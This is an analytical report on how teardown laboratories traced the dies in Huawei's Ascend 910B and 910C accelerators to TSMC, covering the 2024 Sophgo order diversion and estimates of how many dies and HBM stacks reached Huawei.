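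Laboratories reduce this problem by examining a chip of known origin with the same instruments. For the Kirin 9030, the STEEL Team used the MediaTek Helio G99, a cheap phone processor made on TSMC's N6 line, as their reference. The gate pitch and cell height they measured in the G99's dense cells exactly matched WikiChip Fuse's values for N7. They still warn that their fin dimensions come from a few cuts and are approximate, and they trust the differences between the two chips more than the absolute numbers.

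A die's materials and structure provide further clues to which foundry made it. TSMC fills the contacts to N7's transistors with cobalt instead of tungsten, and EDS can tell the two metals apart. Jones points out that SMIC's N+1 separates neighbouring cells with a single gap one gate wide, which TSMC introduced only with N7+. The metal ring at the edge of the die, which keeps out moisture and cracks, can also differ between foundries. So can the alignment marks and test structures in the strips between dies, parts of which may survive when the wafer is cut.

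A full process analysis is more detailed. For example, TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* measures the pitch of every metal layer and the connections between layers, and reconstructs the full set of masks.

### Could SMIC have copied TSMC's process?

If SMIC copied TSMC's process closely enough, these comparisons could not distinguish their dies, and there were reasons to take that possibility seriously. TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* found many similarities between SMIC's first 7 nm process and TSMC's. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* describes SMIC's N+2 process as reputedly a close copy of TSMC's N7. After the 910B teardown, heise online listed three possible explanations: old stock, continued production by TSMC, or a more exact copy by SMIC than anyone had expected.

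Jones thinks SMIC may have borrowed elements of TSMC's process but sees too many differences to call N+1 a copy. N+1 had the same gate and M2 pitches as TSMC's 10 nm process, 66 and 42 nm, but fit 89 million transistors into each square millimetre, nearly as many as N7. Its compact cells and the narrower gap between them made up for the wider pitches. Clarke reports in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights* that TechInsights also found N+1's gate, fin and metal pitches to be wider than usual for a 7 nm process.

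SMIC's N+2 process moved closer to TSMC's N7 but still differed from it in gate pitch, cell height and M1. To copy N7 exactly, SMIC would have had to change all three, and Huawei would have had to redraw its circuits to fit. SMIC could have run a separate process with TSMC's dimensions alongside N+2, but this is unlikely because the Kirin phone chips that Huawei released from 2023 to 2024 were all on N+2.

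Laboratories have to update their references with each new process, however, because individual markers can stop working. SMIC's N+3 has a gate pitch of 57 nm, the same as TSMC's N7 and N6, so that measurement no longer distinguishes the companies' dense cells. N+3 still differs in its shorter cells (228 nm) and much tighter M0 and M1 wiring.

### The Kirin 9000S and the Kirin 9006C

Two earlier teardowns of Huawei products came to opposite conclusions. The first was of the Kirin 9000S, the processor in the Mate 60 Pro, which came out in August 2023. TechInsights already had a sample of SMIC's N+1 process to compare it with, which it had found in July 2022 in a Bitcoin-mining machine called the MinerVa7.

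TechInsights identified the factory and the process generation separately. It attributed the die to SMIC from "various identifying features on the die", which it did not name publicly. The die's structures were finer than those of SMIC's 14 nm process but larger than those of 5 nm processes. TechInsights then measured the gates, fins and lower metal layers, which placed the chip in the 7 nm generation, and identified the process as N+2. The die's area would not have helped, because at 107 mm² the die was only 2 percent larger than the earlier Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made on a 5 nm process.

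Yole Group analysed the chip with optical and scanning electron microscopy, computed tomography and EDS, and its report *Huawei Mate 60 Pro* also describes the process as SMIC's N+2. This agreement is useful because TechInsights' public account contains too little detail for outsiders to check.

The Kirin 9006C appeared a few months later in a Huawei laptop, the Qingyun L540. Huawei's success with the Mate 60 Pro led some people to suspect that SMIC had reached 5 nm. TechInsights took the laptop apart for Bloomberg News, whose article *Huawei Teardown Shows 5nm Chip Made in Taiwan, Not China* (2024) reported on 5 January that TSMC had made the chip in 2020.

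TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* concludes with "high confidence" that TSMC made the laptop's chip, for two main reasons. The die had the same process node and stack of metal layers as the Kirin 9000, a TSMC chip that the firm had already analysed. The package also resembled the Kirin 9000's and was dated week 35 of 2020, which ended on 30 August, about two weeks before the deadline for TSMC's last shipments to Huawei. Huawei had therefore kept the chip for more than three years before selling it in a new laptop.

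This identification was easier than that of the Kirin 9000S, because TechInsights had a closely related chip from a known factory. TechInsights had to recognise the Kirin 9000S's new SMIC process from its resemblance to an older one.

### Why the 910B's layout did not reveal its factory

Before the teardown, Tom's Hardware compared photographs of the two Ascend dies from an enthusiast who posts as Kurnalsalts. They show 32 AI cores on the original 910 and 25 on the 910B, although the newer die is 46 percent larger. Tom's Hardware thought SMIC had made the 910B on its N+1 process. It suggested that SMIC might pack transistors less densely than TSMC, or that Huawei might have made the cores much bigger, though it considered the second explanation unlikely.

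Dividing the area of each die by its number of cores gives 14.3 mm² per core for the 910 and 26.6 mm² for the 910B, an increase of 87 percent. WikiChip puts the density of N7+ at about 1.2 times that of N7, or roughly 109 million transistors per square millimetre, while N+1 has 89 million. Moving an unchanged design from N7+ to N+1 would therefore enlarge it by only about 23 percent. The comparison is rough because the dies also hold memory and connections, but most of the growth must have come from changes to the design.

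The die's area could not have distinguished SMIC's N+1 process from TSMC's N7, because their densities differ by only 2 or 3 percent and the same design would have come out about the same size on either. The number and arrangement of cores could not have identified the foundry either, because Huawei's designers chose both and could have made the same choices for SMIC or TSMC.

Analysts can learn more about the process from a die photograph if part of the design is unchanged from an earlier chip. The medium-sized processor cores of the Kirin 9020 and 9030 have nearly identical architectures, but the 9030's are about 22 percent smaller. The STEEL Team attributes most of this to the move from SMIC's N+2 process to N+3. The comparison measures density, so the team needed cross-sections to find out how SMIC had achieved it.

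### Controlled tests of identification

In commercial teardowns, usually nobody outside the foundry already knows which factory made the die, so it is hard to say how often laboratories get it wrong. Academic researchers have tested related methods on chips whose origin or design they knew.

In *Electronic Forensic Techniques for Manufacturer Attribution*, Helinski, Cole and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States tried to tell two factories apart by electrical measurements alone. They designed a chip with 512 small test circuits: resistors, capacitors and ring oscillators (loops of transistors that switch back and forth at a speed that depends on how the factory made them). One factory made 80 copies in a single batch, including one defective chip. The other made two batches of 40. All the chips had the same design and used an old 350 nm process, so they differed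 only by small manufacturing variations.

No single type of circuit was reliable enough. The best, a kind of capacitor, misclassified 3.8 percent of chips on average, and the worst was little better than chance. The researchers therefore trained a machine-learning program on all the measurements together, setting aside a tenth of the chips at a time for testing. In its best run, the program assigned 157 of the 159 working chips (98.7 percent) to the right factory. Both errors were chips from the first factory assigned to the second.

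This result may exaggerate how well the method recognises factories. The program could also separate the second factory's two batches with up to 98.8 percent accuracy. Since the first factory supplied only one batch, the program may have learned to recognise batches instead of factories. A stricter test would train the program on some batches and try it on others.

In *A Machine Learning Approach to Fab-of-origin Attestation*, Ahmadi, Bidmeshki and colleagues (2016) also applied machine learning to electrical measurements, but they tailored the test to a particular chip design. A factory's quirks affect different circuits differently, and the test uses their effect on that design to decide whether a chip came from an approved factory. The method suits a company checking deliveries of its own product, but a laboratory examining a Huawei accelerator would first need chips of the same design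 whose factory it already knew.

Puschner and colleagues tested whether microscope images can reveal differences between a chip and its design file. They used four chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm process generations, with 3.4 million standard cells in total. One researcher had designed the chips and could not alter them after manufacture, so he secretly changed the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. He made ten changes per chip, and his colleagues had to find them without knowing where to look.

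| Process | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | about 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | about 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | about 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | about 36 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. They also got 517 false alarms, 161 of them caused by dust and debris. That is few compared with 3.4 million cells, but only about one flagged cell in 15 was a real change, and a person had to rule out the rest. All three missed changes were in the 28 nm chip, where the designer had replaced cells with others.

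In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) tested whether better analysis of the same images would help. They compared the positions of the vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and averaged over many copies of each cell to reduce noise. Their method missed none of the changes and raised fewer false alarms on every chip except the 65 nm one. But they also found cells with opposite functions that look practically identical from the back, in all four generations and most often at 28 nm. A sharper microscope might not distinguish them, because the difference can lie in parts of the cell that this kind of image does not show.

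These lookalikes are a serious problem when searching for a few malicious changes. They matter much less when deciding whether a die matches a design file, because hundreds of thousands of other cells can also be compared. The Bochum work therefore supports the idea that a foundry could match an unknown die to a customer's file. The researchers did not test whether a die can be traced to a foundry, since they already knew who had made their chips.

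A few cross-sections are enough to measure the pitches, so nobody would need to image a whole accelerator die to identify its factory. Imaging the 28 nm chip, which had an area of 0.96 mm², took 36 hours. At that speed, a 910B die of 665.61 mm² would take one microscope nearly three years.

### What the silicon does not reveal

A teardown can usually date a die only to the period between the start of production on its process and the date of its package. For the Kirin 9006C, this period was short because TSMC's 5 nm process entered production in 2020 and the package dated from August of that year. TSMC's N7 process has been in mass production since April 2018, so an N7 die in a 2024 package could have been made before or after the September 2020 deadline, unless its design is known to be newer than that. The package date is even less informative if a company stores bare dies and packages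 them later.

The result also applies only to the parts the laboratory examined. In the largest version of the phone with the Kirin 9030, the STEEL Team found memory from Samsung in some units and from CXMT in others. Huawei could likewise sell accelerators with dies from different foundries under one name. The laboratory cannot put an examined chip back into service or give it intact to someone else for a second opinion. Others can check its images, but commercial firms keep much of their evidence for paying clients. Jones, for example, declined to publish SMIC's exact pitches because TechInsights sells them.

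A die's markings and a familiar core design may point to the company that designed it, but to find out who ordered it, someone has to compare the die with the foundry's own design files and order records.

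## What the Ascend teardowns found and how the die was matched to an order

In October 2024, TechInsights identified TSMC as the maker of the Ascend 910B's die, and TSMC found out which of its customers had ordered such dies. Neither company published its evidence at the time, so part of the story comes from journalists' anonymous sources.

### The sequence of events in October 2024

| Date | Event | Who said so |
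|---|---|---|
| 9 October | TechInsights issues its analysis of the die | Asia Times; TechInsights declined to comment |
| 11 October | TSMC discovers that one customer's chips have reached Huawei | An unnamed Taiwanese official |
| 11 October | TSMC's shipments to the customer end | Taiwan's economy ministry, on the record |
| Mid-October | US export control officials meet TSMC executives | An unnamed person, to Bloomberg |
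| By 18 October | The US Commerce Department looks into whether TSMC has made chips for Huawei | Unnamed sources, to The Information |
| 22 October | Bloomberg reports the teardown | Unnamed people |
| 22 October | TSMC says it has contacted the Commerce Department | TSMC, on the record |
| 27 October | Reuters reports that Sophgo ordered a matching die | Two unnamed people; Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei |

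Accounts differ on whether TechInsights published its findings. TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside* also gives 9 October as the release date. But Bloomberg said the report was not public, and Bicheno (2024), in *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip*, wrote on 23 October that TechInsights had not yet published it and that someone had leaked the details. These accounts can both be true if the firm sent the analysis to paying subscribers first, as it later did with the Ascend 910C. In August 2025, TechInsights (2025) confirmed in a public notice that it had analysed the 910B's package and die the year before, but the notice does not name the foundry.

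The best-supported date is 11 October, because Taiwan's economy ministry confirmed that the customer had received no shipments since then. The ministry also said that TSMC had reported the incident without identifying the customer. Chuang and Li write in *Huawei sparks new tech war tensions over advanced chip flows* that TSMC reportedly withheld the name from regulators in general, and that the ministry opened an investigation. The date when TSMC gave the name to the US government is not public.

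TweakTown's later dates are wrong. It says TSMC learned of the discovery on 23 October and stopped supplying Sophgo a few days afterwards. By then TSMC had already answered Bloomberg's questions about the teardown, and the ministry says shipments ended almost two weeks earlier. TweakTown seems to have mistaken the dates of news reports for the dates of the events.

Sources also disagree on a smaller point, which is when TSMC announced that it had contacted Washington. TechNode (2024) says Monday, 21 October, TrendForce's *TSMC Alerts U.S. to Possible AI Chip Violation Involving Huawei’s 910B* (2024) says Tuesday, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC notifies U.S. of reported use of its chip in Huawei product* (2024) says Wednesday. The time difference between Taiwan and the United States could explain the gap between Tuesday and Wednesday. Monday is probably a mistake, since TSMC was responding to news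 that broke on Tuesday.

The date of the contact is less certain. The unnamed Taiwanese official said TSMC notified both governments immediately, which suggests 11 October or soon after. But Bloomberg's source said the mid-October meeting dealt with TSMC's supply chain, including whether distributors might give China access to restricted technology, and did not cover the TechInsights report. The meeting may have come before TSMC's notification, or TSMC may have reported the diversion without mentioning the teardown.

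TSMC said little publicly in the meantime. On 18 October it responded to news of the US inquiry by saying it was ready to take "prompt action to ensure compliance" (Lim, 2024). According to the ministry, TSMC had stopped shipping to the customer a week earlier.

### What alerted TSMC

News organisations also disagreed about what prompted TSMC to go to the authorities. SiliconANGLE's *TSMC notifies US of potential attempt to make Huawei chip* (2024) summarises both versions. The Financial Times reported that TSMC received an order for a processor resembling the 910B and alerted US officials. Reuters' sources said TSMC came forward after TechInsights found the die. The difference matters because it bears on whether TSMC's own checks or an outside laboratory caught the diversion.

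The Financial Times' account must be incomplete. The Huawei accelerator that TechInsights opened already contained a TSMC die, so TSMC must have filled at least one earlier order for the same design. If a new order did raise suspicion in October, it was a repeat order.

The two versions are compatible if TSMC heard about the teardown, searched its records and found that a customer had a current order for the same chip. According to TrendForce, the Financial Times' source said TSMC then talked to the customer and the Commerce Department. The two days between TechInsights' analysis and TSMC's discovery make it likely that the teardown came first, but all accounts of the trigger come from unnamed people.

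### From the die to the order

TechInsights could tell from the silicon that TSMC had made the die, but not when or for whom. Bloomberg wrote that it was unclear how and when Huawei had obtained the chips. Bicheno thought Huawei might have stockpiled them before the ban, and heise online noted that Huawei had reportedly bought chips worth billions of euros in 2020. The dies could not have been leftovers from the original Ascend 910, whose die is about a third smaller and has a different layout. But TSMC could in principle have made the new design before the September 2020 deadline, and Bloomberg noted that Huawei might have designed or ordered it by then.

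TSMC could have compared the size, markings or layout of the die from the accelerator with its design files, then checked its records for the customer, the number of wafers ordered and the date. It has not publicly explained how it made the match.

Matching the die to an order required cooperation from TechInsights and TSMC, which had no obligation to each other. TSMC had to learn enough about TechInsights' findings, from the firm or from someone with access to its report, to know what to search for. It then had to search its own records, even though a match could expose it to a penalty. It did not need Sophgo's help because it already had the design file and the order.

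Huawei and Sophgo could in theory have provided the same evidence, since Huawei knows what its die looks like and Sophgo knows what it ordered. Both deny any such business. Their cooperation, or that of whoever packaged and transported the dies, would matter more for finding out what happened after the dies left TSMC.

The public evidence that the matching order was Sophgo's still comes mainly from Reuters' two unnamed sources. TSMC declined to comment on their account, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024), and the Commerce Department said it was aware of possible violations but would not comment on any investigation. Checking the match independently would require both the die and TSMC's confidential files.

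### Huawei's reply

Huawei told Bloomberg that it had not "produced any chips via TSMC" since the United States changed the rules in 2020. This could be literally true if another company placed the orders. Huawei did not say that TechInsights had misidentified the die, and it did not explain where the die came from.

TechInsights was able to buy a card with a 910B, so Huawei's other statement, that it had never launched the chip, does not mean that it never sold it. Huawei did not answer AFP's questions about the diversion.

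### The Ascend 910C teardown

TechInsights examined the 910C the following year. On 25 August 2025, it announced that it had received the chip and completed its first analyses, which it released only to subscribers. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported the results on 3 October, this time based on a statement by TechInsights itself. The firm had examined multiple samples and found that TSMC made the logic dies. The memory was an older generation of HBM and came from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix.

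TSMC replied that the die was the same one "analyzed by this organization in October 2024", referring to TechInsights, according to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*. TSMC added that it had not made the die more recently or with more advanced technology, and that production and sales of the chips had since stopped. This was more informative than its 2024 statements, because TSMC now publicly accepted that it had made the die in Huawei's product and indicated that production had continued until about October 2024.

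The reply is plausible because the 910C contains two dies of the 910B's design. Huawei could have stored TSMC dies and packaged them a year or more after the last delivery. But only TSMC's production records could confirm that TSMC stopped making the die in 2024, since a die made later would look the same.

TSMC's reply also covers only the Ascend die. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) say they believe Huawei has used shell companies to have TSMC make other chips, including network switches and a data-centre processor on the more advanced 5 nm process. If they are right, Huawei had routes to TSMC besides the Ascend orders. But they present no teardown measurements for these chips, so their claim is much weaker evidence than TechInsights' examination of the 910C.

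The Korean memory raises a different legal question from the logic dies. The United States announced controls on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Before then, memory makers could still sell HBM to many Chinese companies, though not knowingly to Huawei. Patel and colleagues write that Samsung's Chinese customers passed its memory on to Huawei, and that much of it arrived shortly before the controls took effect.

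Some of the HBM may have arrived after the controls took effect. SemiAnalysis describes a scheme in which companies shipped HBM to China packaged with a cheap logic die, because the finished product was too slow to need a licence. Buyers could then unsolder the memory and use it in an AI accelerator. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that they thought this route had closed. TechInsights could identify who made the memory in a 910C, but that does not show whether the memory came from stock bought before the controls or from a later shipment.

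### When TSMC made the dies

TSMC made the dies found in the 910C teardown after it stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, although some secondary accounts wrongly say it made them before then. TSMC's reply refers to production that stopped in about October 2024, and Taiwan's economy ministry said shipments to the customer had ended on 11 October of that year. Moolenaar's letter dates Sophgo's orders to 2023 and 2024.

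The mistake is easy to make because TSMC's statements contain two cut-off dates. It stopped supplying Huawei directly in September 2020, and it stopped making the diverted chips four years later. Huawei did use TSMC chips from before the 2020 deadline in other products, including the Kirin 9006C in its Qingyun laptop. TechInsights analysed the 910B in October 2024, so TSMC must have made that die earlier.

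### Do all 910Bs and 910Cs contain TSMC dies?

In April 2025, SemiAnalysis made a broader claim than TechInsights. It wrote that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs, and that "every single one used TSMC dies". It did not say how many chips they examined, when Huawei made them or who the others were.

Outsiders can check only part of this. TechInsights' findings support SemiAnalysis's claim for at least one 910B and several 910Cs, but the firm did not announce that it had received the 910C until August 2025, four months after the claim. TechInsights may have had earlier samples that it did not announce. The US government has not published any teardown results. Tom's Hardware reports that officials told CSIS that TSMC had made the dies, but the passage does not include the number of accelerators they had opened.

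If a share p of all the chips contain SMIC dies and laboratories pick n chips at random, the chance that all n contain TSMC dies is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 26 percent, ten chips would all contain TSMC dies about 5 percent of the time, so ten matching results could not rule out that SMIC made a quarter of the dies. With 30 chips, the SMIC share that sampling would miss 5 percent of the time falls to about 10 percent.

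Real samples are also not random. A laboratory buys what it can find, and several cards from one seller may come from the same production batch. Cards made at different times could also contain dies from different foundries, because Huawei could have switched. The 910B appeared in servers as early as 2022, before the orders that Moolenaar describes, so either TSMC began making the die earlier or another foundry, most likely SMIC, made the first ones.

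In the same April article, SemiAnalysis attributed "the vast majority" of 910Bs and 910Cs to TSMC, and Patel and colleagues wrote in September that Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 included dies from both TSMC and SMIC. The claim about "every single one" therefore describes an unknown number of samples rather than every Ascend made. It suggests that TSMC dies were common in these chips, but it cannot show that SMIC made none of the dies.

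TechInsights has also identified SMIC as the maker of Huawei's phone processors, most recently the Kirin 9030 in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025). There is therefore little reason to suspect that it attributes Huawei's chips to TSMC by default.

### The Ascend 950

No laboratory appears to have published a physical teardown of the Ascend 950 by early December 2026. Huawei launched the first version, the 950PR, with the Atlas 350 accelerator card on 20 March 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM*.

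Epoch AI states that SMIC makes the 950's computing dies on its N+3 process, but does not cite a teardown. The claim is plausible because the 950 is a new design, so Huawei could not have built it from its stock of 910B dies, and because its smaller dies would suit a foundry with a low yield.

Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, examined a working 950PR without opening it. They had each core read through a 128 MiB chain of memory addresses and timed the reads. The cores fell into two groups with similar patterns of delay, one group per die, which confirmed that the chip has two computing dies. Such tests can show how the cores share memory, but not which factory made the dies.

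Shan and Patel also found that the 950 comes in many variants with different numbers of cores. They attribute this partly to defects and to dies that miss their speed or power targets. The 910B also came in at least four variants, and TechInsights found a TSMC die in the one it examined, so having many variants is not necessarily a sign of low yield at SMIC.

The type of memory is also uncertain. TrendForce describes the 950PR's memory as HBM developed by Huawei. Epoch AI thinks it is more likely a slower type similar to phone memory, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the computing dies for HBM. Opening the package would help settle this too.

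The argument that SMIC made the 950's die resembles the reasoning that misled analysts about the 910B. CSET believed SMIC made the 910B and suggested that Huawei had reduced the number of active cores because of SMIC's poor yields or limited capacity, but that doesn't explain the reduction in a 910B with a TSMC die. The argument is stronger for the 950 because TSMC has cut off Sophgo and faces closer scrutiny, but it still depends on what Huawei should have been able to obtain.

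A laboratory with an Ascend 950 could test the attribution directly by comparing the chip with the Kirin 9030. The STEEL Team and colleagues have already measured SMIC's N+3 process in that chip.

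## How many dies reached Huawei

Published estimates of how many TSMC-made dies reached Huawei run from more than 2 million to about 3 million, and the main ones date from early 2025. A teardown can show that TSMC made a particular die, but not how many more like it left the factory. TSMC could count them from its own records but has not published a number.

### The three estimates

The lowest figure comes from the think tank CSIS. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million logic dies for the Ascend 910B and that Huawei now had all of them. Tom's Hardware reported this minimum as a maximum, "as many as two million".

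Lennart Heim of RAND gave a higher estimate. In April 2025 he told Reuters, in a story reprinted by Claims Journal, that TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching the design Sophgo ordered, and that these had probably ended up with Huawei. His RAND commentary later that month, *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), gives approximately 3 million dies. SemiAnalysis estimated 2.9 million the same month, and in September Patel and colleagues gave "more than 2.9M".

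None of the three explains how it reached its number. CSIS relies on unnamed officials, and Heim gives no source. SemiAnalysis sells its data to subscribers, so outsiders cannot inspect the model behind its charts.

The estimates are probably not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. CSIS thanks Heim for comments on drafts of its report, and Heim and SemiAnalysis published nearly the same number within about a week of each other. The US Commerce Department was investigating TSMC at the time and could have obtained its order records, so all three figures may come from the same officials. McGuire also writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that TSMC made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, but does not give a source.

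The sources may also have counted different things. An investigator with TSMC's order records could multiply the number of wafers by the number of dies on each, but that total would include defective dies. If the 2.9 million were such a total, the number of working dies might be close to 2 million, which would reconcile SemiAnalysis with CSIS. But SemiAnalysis treats all 2.9 million as usable. It says they are enough for 800,000 910Bs, with one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, with two each, which adds up to exactly 2.9 million.

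### A check from the price of the wafers

SemiAnalysis estimates that the wafers ordered through Sophgo cost $500 million, which allows a rough check on the number of dies. Dividing this sum by the price of a wafer gives the number of wafers, and the die size and TSMC's defect rate then give the number of working dies.

TSMC does not publish its prices. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Will Reportedly Charge $20,000 Per 3nm Wafer* cites a DIGITIMES figure of $10,000 for an N7 wafer and notes that large customers may pay less. CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* describes a cost model that puts a 7 nm wafer at $9,346. At $10,000 per wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers.

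A standard formula estimates how many whole dies of area A fit on a wafer of diameter d:

Dies per wafer = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Dividing the wafer's area by the area of the 910B's die gives 106 dies per wafer. The second term, which allows for losses at the edge, reduces this to 80, which is CSIS's count. At 80 dies each, the 50,000 wafers would hold about 4 million dies, including defective ones.

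The simplest model of yield assumes that defects fall at random across the wafer and that one defect ruins a die:

Yield = exp(−A × D)

Here D is the number of defects per square centimetre, and A is 6.66 cm². With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 51 percent of the dies work, which leaves about 2.1 million. With 0.05, 72 percent work, which leaves about 2.9 million. The calculation can therefore produce either CSIS's figure or SemiAnalysis's, depending on the defect rate.

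The table starts from the first of these results and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Working dies |
|---|---|
| None ($500 million, $10,000 per wafer, 0.1 defects per cm²) | 2.1 million |
| Wafer price of $12,000 | 1.7 million |
| Wafer price of $9,346 | 2.2 million |
| Wafer price of $8,000 | 2.6 million |
| Total spending of $600 million | 2.5 million |
| 0.09 defects per cm² | 2.2 million |
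| 0.05 defects per cm² | 2.9 million |
| Half of the defective dies still usable | 3.0 million |

There is good evidence that TSMC's 7 nm process had about 0.1 defects per square centimetre in its early years. AnandTech's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* reports a rate of 0.09 three quarters after volume production began. CSIS gives a defect-free yield of about 41.5 percent for Nvidia's first 7 nm processors from TSMC in 2020. If those were A100s, which measure 826 mm², that yield implies a rate of 0.11.

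TSMC's defect rate had probably fallen by 2023, since it had had several more years to improve the process, though no published source puts the rate at 0.05. Huawei could also have used some imperfect dies. CSIS notes that chip designers almost always build in spare parts so they can switch off a faulty section and sell the rest, and Huawei sold the 910B in at least four variants. Both points favour a total nearer 3 million dies than 2 million, if the $500 million figure is right.

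The $500 million and the 2.9 million dies are both SemiAnalysis's figures, so the calculation shows that they are consistent but doesn't confirm either. Reuters offers some separate support for the $500 million. About a week before SemiAnalysis published, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more and that the rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. A maximum fine of $1 billion corresponds to transactions of $500 million. But SemiAnalysis mentions the $1 billion in its article, so it may have derived its estimate from the penalty in the same way. If the maximum fine were more than $1 billion, the value of the transactions and the number of dies would be proportionally higher.

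### From dies to accelerators

News reports sometimes confuse dies with finished accelerators. Notebookcheck, for example, wrote that Huawei had obtained TSMC dies for nearly three million Ascend chips, which would be true only if every die had gone into a 910B. A 910C needs two dies, so 2 million dies are enough for 1 million 910Cs, and 2.9 million for 1.45 million.

Packaging reduces these numbers further. At the 75 percent survival rate that CSIS's sources gave, Huawei would get 750,000 working accelerators from 2 million dies, or about 1.09 million from 2.9 million. Each packaging failure wastes two good logic dies and may waste the memory beside them.

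Heim equates the dies' total computing power to that of about 1 million Nvidia H100s, a chip introduced in 2022 that the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China. At 390 teraflops per die, 2.9 million dies have the peak speed of 1.14 million H100s, which run at 989 teraflops each. After packaging losses of 25 percent, the equivalent is 860,000. In practice the Ascends would probably do less. The 910C has 79 percent of an H100's speed on paper, but the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly measured only about 60 percent when running trained models. Even so, the total is far above estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China, which Heim writes typically run to tens of thousands.

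HBM was a second limit on how many chips Huawei could build. Epoch AI counts 128 GB of memory in a 910C, which has two dies, and 64 GB in a 910B, which has one. The stacks Huawei stockpiled hold 16 GB each, so both chips need four stacks per die.

Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million HBM stacks from abroad. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the last month before the US controls took full effect. The 13 million stacks would be enough for 3.25 million dies, but other Chinese companies also wanted HBM, and Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent went to Huawei. That leaves 10.4 million stacks, enough for 2.6 million dies.

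Huawei's share of the memory is therefore slightly too small for the larger estimate of the die stockpile, but it would cover the smaller estimate and leave enough stacks for another 600,000 dies. Any dies that SMIC made for the same chips would have used some of this memory too. So even if Huawei received 2.9 million good dies, it may not have been able to use them all without smuggled or Chinese-made HBM.

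### Ascend output in 2024 and 2025

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 for 2025. Other analysts broadly agree about 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) compares several estimates, most of which put 910B shipments that year at 400,000 to 450,000. The exception is the Financial Times, which estimates 200,000.

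Estimates for 2025 vary more. You et al. cite the research firm Bernstein, Bloomberg and the US Commerce Department. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports a forecast by the Japanese securities firm Mizuho.

| Source | 910B | 910C | All Ascends in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
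| Mizuho | not given | not given | 700,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | about 300,000 | not given |
| Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 |
| You and colleagues (best estimate) | about 200,000 | about 600,000 | about 800,000 |

The Commerce Department's figure is much lower than the others. You et al. suggest that it may cover only chips made entirely in China, without TSMC dies or Korean memory. If so, it is consistent with the higher totals, and the gap between them shows how much Huawei still depended on foreign parts. You et al. base their own estimate of the 910C on SemiAnalysis's figure, which they prefer because it comes with far more detail than the others, so their total is not an independent check on it.

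SemiAnalysis's figures for the two years add up to shipments of roughly 610,000 910Bs and 700,000 910Cs, which contain about 2 million dies. If a quarter of the 910Cs failed in packaging, Huawei used nearly 2.5 million dies. A stockpile of 2.9 million would have covered this with about 400,000 left over, even if SMIC had made none. With a stockpile of 2 million, Huawei would have needed about half a million from SMIC.

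Nvidia reportedly shipped 1 million H20s to China in 2024, about twice the number of Ascends. The H20 was a slower chip that Nvidia could then legally sell there. McGuire gives the H200, which computes about as fast as the H100, more than six times the H20's processing power. A million H20s therefore had the peak computing power of fewer than 170,000 H100s. You et al. estimate the same year's Ascends at 180,000 H100s, so by this measure Huawei's chips supplied at least as much computing power as the H20s. Peak speed understates the H20's usefulness, though, because Nvidia built it for running finished models, which depends heavily on fast memory, and its software was much better than Huawei's.

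### How long the stockpile lasted

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months, or by about June 2026. They thought Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without those dies.

Epoch AI's more recent account is broadly similar. Epoch AI says Huawei used much of its stock of foreign logic dies and memory in 2025, and assumes in its model that Huawei will use the rest in 2026. Neither Huawei nor TSMC has said how many dies remain.

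Huawei was still selling the 910C in the summer of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that it would produce about 430,000 of them that year. Epoch AI bases this estimate on the memory Huawei had left, including smuggled HBM, and does not say where the logic dies would come from. At two dies per chip and a packaging survival rate of 75 percent, those chips would take about 1.15 million dies. With the 2.5 million for the previous two years, the total is more than 3.6 million, at least 700,000 more than the larger estimate of the stockpile. If these production figures are roughly right, SMIC must have made a substantial number of 910-series dies by the end of 2026.

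Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C had sold out there by late August. An empty die stockpile could explain this, but so could a memory shortage or strong demand.

### The move to SMIC

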